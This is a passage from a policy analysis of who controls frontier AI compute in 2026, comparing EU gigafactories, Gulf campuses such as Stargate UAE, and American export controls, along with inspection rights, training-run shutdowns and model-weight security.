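The gigafactories will depend on American chips from the start. Virkkunen said in 2025 that the EU could not yet design and make such chips and planned to buy them abroad. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the regulation excludes "high-risk vendors", a term the EU has applied to Huawei in telecoms networks. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reported that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. In June 2026 every known bidder planned to use only Nvidia chips, according to Clubic. Techzine reported that 18 members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission about relying on one supplier, and that Regnier declined to address the point directly.

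The tender does little to change this. It requires a plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening but only encourages European chips. The criterion covering strategic autonomy and European technology makes up 12% of a bid's quality score, compared with 40% for financial feasibility. EuroHPC does, however, reject bids that score too low on either.

EU buyers normally need no American licence for AI chips today, but that could change quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States withdrew before companies had to comply, put four of the ten possible hosts (Poland, Czechia, Greece and Portugal) in its middle tier. The basic limit of about 50,000 H100s per country would have been too low for even one medium gigafactory without a special authorisation.

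American rules also affect which customers a gigafactory can serve. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a gigafactory would need an American licence to rent Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing, even if its own public governance body had approved those customers.

The Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage companies to design AI chips in Europe and eventually make them there, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The delay to JUPITER's European processors suggests that this will take longer than the 18 months a consortium has to open its first phase. By June 2026, no consortium had formally committed to using European chips.

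## Who controls frontier compute in December 2026

### World shares by country and owner

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence, since these five companies also own chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

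| What Epoch AI counts | Latest estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | US 72%, China about 10%, since 2022 | Customs records can miss smuggled chips |
| Who owns them | Five American companies, 71%, end of 2025 | Joint owners do not appear |
| Who uses them | Five leading developers, 6.1 million H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Wide ranges: Google DeepMind's figure could be 1.0 to 2.5 million |
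| The largest sites | 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing load | Covers about 46% of world AI compute (90% range: 30% to 79%) |

State money hardly shows up in these figures. If a technology company and outside investors own a data centre together, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* may assign all its chips to the technology company. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the tenant's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use separately. OpenAI ranked first by estimated use at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

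China's share depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less with the same electricity. Neither figure includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's 5% to about 7.5%.

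*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on the longer trend. It covers about 500 machines, each of which had at least 1% of the leading machine's computing power when it opened. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The data covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, but the real shift was probably larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The study put the American share at 75% in March 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 72% uses a different method, so the lower figure does not show a decline.

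The public share can also fall without states spending less, because Pilz and colleagues class a company's machine as private unless a government supplied more than a quarter of the money or owns part of it. The gigafactory in the earlier example, whose public buyers cover 22.7% of the cost, would count as private. A Humain site could count as public or private, depending on whether money from the PIF is treated as government funding.

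### The Gulf's share

If the 96 sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, the world total is about 33 GW of computing load, with a range of 19 to 50 GW. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measures its coverage in computing power, not watts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together had 943 MW of data centres running in 2026, or 2.9% of 33 GW. That includes conventional data centres, so their share of AI compute is lower.

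The 70,000 chips that the United States licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025 give a lower figure, since they would draw about 136 MW, or 0.4% of the world total. Microsoft and other companies also have chips in the region, and approved buyers in the UAE have been able to import more without a licence since July, so the Gulf's share of running capacity is probably about 1%. The first phase of Stargate UAE would add another 0.6 percentage points. In Epoch AI's data, the largest AI data centre outside the United States is in Malaysia. Its capacity is 473 MW, about the same as that of all the data centres in Saudi Arabia combined.

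The Gulf looks much larger when announced capacity is counted. A widely copied ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, put the UAE second worldwide, which is possible only if it counted planned campuses along with running ones. Federal Reserve (2026) charts show planned and running capacity separately. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW of announced projects in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, together equal to about a quarter of what runs worldwide today. If all of them were completed, they would make up only 2.3% of the roughly 370 GW it forecasts worldwide for 2031.

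A small share of compute can be enough for frontier work if the chips are in one place. The first phase of Stargate UAE will hold about as many chips as the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. But the Gulf states have not pooled their capacity. Yasir Atalan of CSIS argues they need to treat it as "a shared regional project", according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

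### Territory, cloud provider and chip supplier

National totals do not show who controls the chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025), a study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, separates three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and what nationality the chip suppliers are.

The researchers examined the cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres, of nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market, and recorded whether customers could rent AI chips in each region. They found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. European cloud companies were minor worldwide but played a significant role in Europe.

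This approach is useful because a country can do well on one question and badly on the others. An American cloud region in a Gulf state, for example, is on the host's territory, but the host neither owns it nor supplies its chips. However, the method counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. It also leaves out private clusters, which include many of the largest training sites, and the cloud companies that make up the other 30% of the market.

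It also does not show who uses the chips. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that customers can "dial in remotely" from anywhere. Humain and the American chip company Groq host a service in Saudi Arabia with users in more than 130 countries, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*.

Another gap in the method is that it treats owner and operator as one, which works for most public clouds but not for the Gulf campuses. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the method counts the territory and owner as Emirati and the supplier as American, but leaves out the American companies that will run the machines. In New York, the UAE has ownership without territory. EnterpriseAM reports that G42's subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site there from 18 MW to 60 MW and borrowed $550 million from HSBC in June.

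Some governments accept such gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Others buy products that American companies market as sovereign. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these products increase domestic control over computing, data and models but often change how a country depends on its suppliers.

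### Five projects compared

The six points of control give a more detailed comparison than the three questions. In this comparison, the Humain site is the one planned with xAI, and the public supercomputer is JUPITER.

| | Stargate UAE | Humain and xAI | Aligned | JUPITER | Large EU gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | First 200 MW due, opening unconfirmed | Framework agreement | Running and expanding | Running | No site chosen |
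| Finance | G42 pays for buildings; who pays for all the chips is undisclosed | Humain and its lenders; xAI's share undisclosed | MGX, AIP and Global Infrastructure Partners; split undisclosed | EuroHPC half, German governments half | Private consortium; public buyers pay after opening |
| Site and power | Khazna and state utilities | Humain and Saudi utilities | Aligned and local utilities | German research centre and local utilities | Consortium and local utilities |
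| Chip supply | Nvidia; G42's exemption ends in April 2027 | American; which licence applies is undisclosed | Tenants arrange their own | Nvidia, already installed | Probably Nvidia; normally no licence needed |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle; division of work undisclosed | Humain and xAI; division of work undisclosed | Aligned runs buildings, tenants run servers | German research centre | Staff of the European coordinator or host |
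| Use | OpenAI; length of contract and any Emirati share undisclosed | xAI; any Saudi share undisclosed | Large technology companies; contracts undisclosed | EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre choose projects | Public buyers for their share, other customers for the rest |
| Law | Emirati and American | Saudi and American | American, and Latin American for some sites | German, EU and American export law | Host country, EU and American export law |

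The undisclosed terms are mostly about money, operation and use, so outsiders can more easily see who might stop one of the private or Gulf projects than who decides what it does every day.

### Washington's control through chips

Pilz and colleagues argue that the United States could block chips for foreign state projects that threatened its lead in computing. Soliman's similar but more hopeful conclusion is that exports keep the world's AI on American infrastructure and under American security rules. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes similar leverage in the AI Diffusion Rule, because data-centre companies had to report the locations of their chips and closed model weights to get an exemption.

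The comparison supports this argument as far as supply goes. Even the two European projects need American chips, and China cannot offer a comparable alternative. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

The strongest reply is that refusing the next shipment gives Washington little control over chips it has already allowed to be exported. Political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that the uncertainty over G42's status will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". If she is right, US officials will rarely want to use their power to refuse shipments.

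The US government can decide who builds the next large data centre much more easily than it can direct existing ones. Its daily influence at Stargate UAE will come mainly from its authority over OpenAI and Oracle as American companies. It would have much less influence at a site where G42 ran its own chips for its own customers.

### The host state's control through land and power

Supporters of "sovereign AI" in the Gulf argue that domestic law, not a foreign cloud company, should govern sensitive systems. Eric Leandri, who runs the Emirati infrastructure company Aleria, told The National that the UAE does not need this for most of its work, but that in the other 30% "it's the most critical" (*UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). Aleria agreed in March 2026 to buy Nvidia systems for this purpose.

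Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* also supports the argument, using a model of data-centre investment in which the time it takes to get electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A state that can connect a site to power quickly can therefore ask for good terms before construction starts.

Using this power becomes expensive once the site is open. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the annual cost of a gigawatt, shutting down the first phase of Stargate UAE would waste about $5 million a day. Much of that loss would fall on G42, Abu Dhabi's own company. A shutdown would also make other tenants hesitate to sign contracts there.

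Seizing the site would be a bigger threat than turning it off, because the state could keep using the chips for years. The argument for host control therefore holds in emergencies and in negotiations before construction, but it is much weaker during normal operation, when a host that wants rent has little reason to interfere.

### Investors' influence over AI companies

Dario Amodei warned that Gulf investors could gain soft power over Anthropic through the promise of future money. Public evidence suggests their formal power is small. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic's listing documents, filed on 26 October 2026, name no Gulf investor with 5% or more of the company. At the expected valuation of $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, a 5% stake would cost at least $75 billion, more than MGX raised for its first fund.

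The strongest reply is that several related funds can each stay below 5%. Anthropic's backers include MGX and investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and to IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and IHC. American rules combine the stakes of investors who agree to act as a group, but outsiders would struggle to prove an informal agreement. Even so, the funds would need a very large combined stake to outvote other shareholders, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's board.

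A listing should also weaken the soft power that Amodei described, because a listed company can raise money from many other investors. State funds have gained much more say over where data centres are located, as at Aligned, than over the companies that develop AI.

### The laboratory as tenant

Epoch AI comes closest to arguing that the tenant controls the compute. It counts users separately because it considers who uses compute an important influence on how AI develops. Winston Ma's warning about "empty servers" in the Gulf rests on a similar view, that a campus without a committed customer is worth little.

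OpenAI has a strong position in Abu Dhabi because it does not depend on the site, and G42 would find it much harder to replace OpenAI than OpenAI would to replace G42. Epoch AI estimates the first phase at 253,000 H100 equivalents, about 15% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 GW then and had roughly tripled each year. If it kept tripling, it would draw about 17 GW at the end of 2027, and the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would be 6% of that.

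But tenants still depend on the companies that supply their compute. Cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with it, according to Epoch AI. If an operator cuts off a tenant, the tenant can claim damages under its contract, but those would not replace the compute it needs to finish a training run. The view also applies to less compute than it seems to, because most AI compute probably does not go to the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Other companies use much of it to recommend products, target advertisements or serve cloud customers.

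Of the four arguments, this one best describes normal operations at a leased frontier site. The laboratory chooses what to train and when to stop, unless the operator or a government intervenes. The argument does not apply to JUPITER, where public bodies choose the projects.

### Who could halt a training run

If OpenAI were training a model in Abu Dhabi and a government wanted the run stopped, OpenAI could end it, or an operator could suspend OpenAI's access within minutes. The UAE could cut the power or order the site to close. The American government could pressure OpenAI and Oracle or, under the powers it claims over exported chips, order them to stop using the machines.

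Stopping one site would not necessarily end the project. Developers regularly save their progress during a training run so that they can continue after a failure. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights and other data needed to resume training might take up 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send this data to Texas in about 19 minutes. If OpenAI had enough free chips there, it could resume training the same day.

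Permanently ending a training run requires authority over the developer wherever it operates. OpenAI's management has that authority. A suitable law could give it to the American government, but export rules do not let officials halt an American company's training at home. The UAE can stop OpenAI only in the UAE. If an Emirati company trained a model on G42's own machines, the UAE could stop the run, while the American government could only threaten to cut off the company's future chips, updates or access to American services.

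The public bodies that grant computing time on JUPITER can also withdraw it, but public buyers at a gigafactory would control only their own share. The EU could require all of a gigafactory's customers to stop dangerous runs, but it would have to write that rule into law or into the operator's contract.

### Who could admit inspectors

Inspectors need the host state's permission to enter the country and the site owner's permission to enter the building. They can learn little about what the chips are running by looking at them, so they also need the operator's records. To learn what a model can do, they need the developer's help. At Aligned, even the owners cannot give inspectors access to a tenant's model.

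Existing checks in the Gulf are mostly meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. The Middle East Institute has asked the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements for G42 and Humain, so companies know what they must do. New Lines Institute (2026) proposes tiered chip-security rules to prevent diversion. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends a general framework in place of individual deals. Any of these could make inspections more predictable. But an approved customer could pass every diversion check and still train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need the right to ask about training.

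Analysts can use satellite images to study data centres without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests them as one way to verify future AI agreements. Analysts can find large buildings, generators and cooling equipment in the images and use them to estimate a site's power. The images cannot show which model is running, and they can be out of date, as at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI also has trouble with standard Amazon data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without visible cooling fans.

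The gigafactories are a good place to introduce stronger inspections because EuroHPC already plans a technical audit before it pays. It could add a right to check security and very large training runs to the same contract. Adding this right later would be harder because the operator would already have promised capacity to other customers.

### Model weights in a foreign state

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for protecting weights. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that a developer can probably stop:

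| Level | Attackers a developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Unlike a foreign hacker, a host state can enter a data centre, pressure local staff, or control the telephone and power companies. Protection that would stop a skilled agency working from abroad may therefore fail against the same agency at home. Project Raven, the Emirati spying operation, is a reason to take this risk seriously in the UAE. The partners in Stargate UAE have not published which security level the site will meet or whether OpenAI will keep its most advanced weights there.

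Developers can encrypt weights so that they are readable only inside approved chips, allow very few people near the machines, and limit how much data leaves. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would pass through a link of 10 gigabits a second in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take 18 days, giving guards time to notice. Such a limit could work for a small group of servers that answer questions in text, but it would not stop a thief who carried out a storage drive.

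It also conflicts with training across several sites. A 100-terabit-per-second link, the fastest in the earlier example, could carry all the weights in a sixth of a second. If the UAE spreads its campus out to protect it from missiles, developers that train across the sites will have to rely more on encryption and staff checks.

The safest choice is to keep the newest weights at home and use foreign sites for models that would do less damage if stolen. Since the United States repealed its licence requirement for closed weights in November 2026, this decision has rested mainly with the developers, who may feel pressure to use whatever chips are available. A host state that stole the weights would be unusually well placed to benefit, because it would already have the chips to run them.

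### Authoritarian governments with large compute

The Carnegie Endowment argues that democracies should host more of the world's AI data centres and warns that the American lead is fragile. Part of the concern is that an authoritarian government could use AI to watch its population, though that takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

A state would need about 13 GB300 racks to have an AI system read everything that 11 million residents wrote or received, assuming 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per person each day and a reading speed of 100,000 tokens a second per rack. Real systems might need several times as many, especially for video. The first phase of Stargate UAE will have about 1,400 racks, but keeping gigawatt campuses out of the Gulf would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

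Large campuses matter more for a state's independence and bargaining power. With enough chips, a government could train its own advanced models, sell computing time to other states, or threaten to withhold it. It would still need skilled people, without whom "the investment sits idle", as Spring Fu of Abu Dhabi's AI university told Khaleej Times (*How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent*, 2026). For now, American companies would do much of the skilled work at Stargate UAE.

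Soliman told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty" and that it will gain autonomy by building within the American system. If he is right, the usual reassurance that Gulf states depend on American companies will weaken as their own staff learn to run the machines. This is a good reason to agree on inspections and security early, while Gulf states still need their partners' help.

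Whether democracies could keep this capacity by building faster depends partly on chip supply. Zanon considers electricity the main limit, in which case fast construction in the Gulf adds to the world total. Europe 2031 argues that chip production is already close to its maximum, so chips for Europe would come partly from the American share and partly from the shares of countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Faster grid connections in democracies would help under either view, but they would not restrict what authoritarian governments do with the chips they already have.
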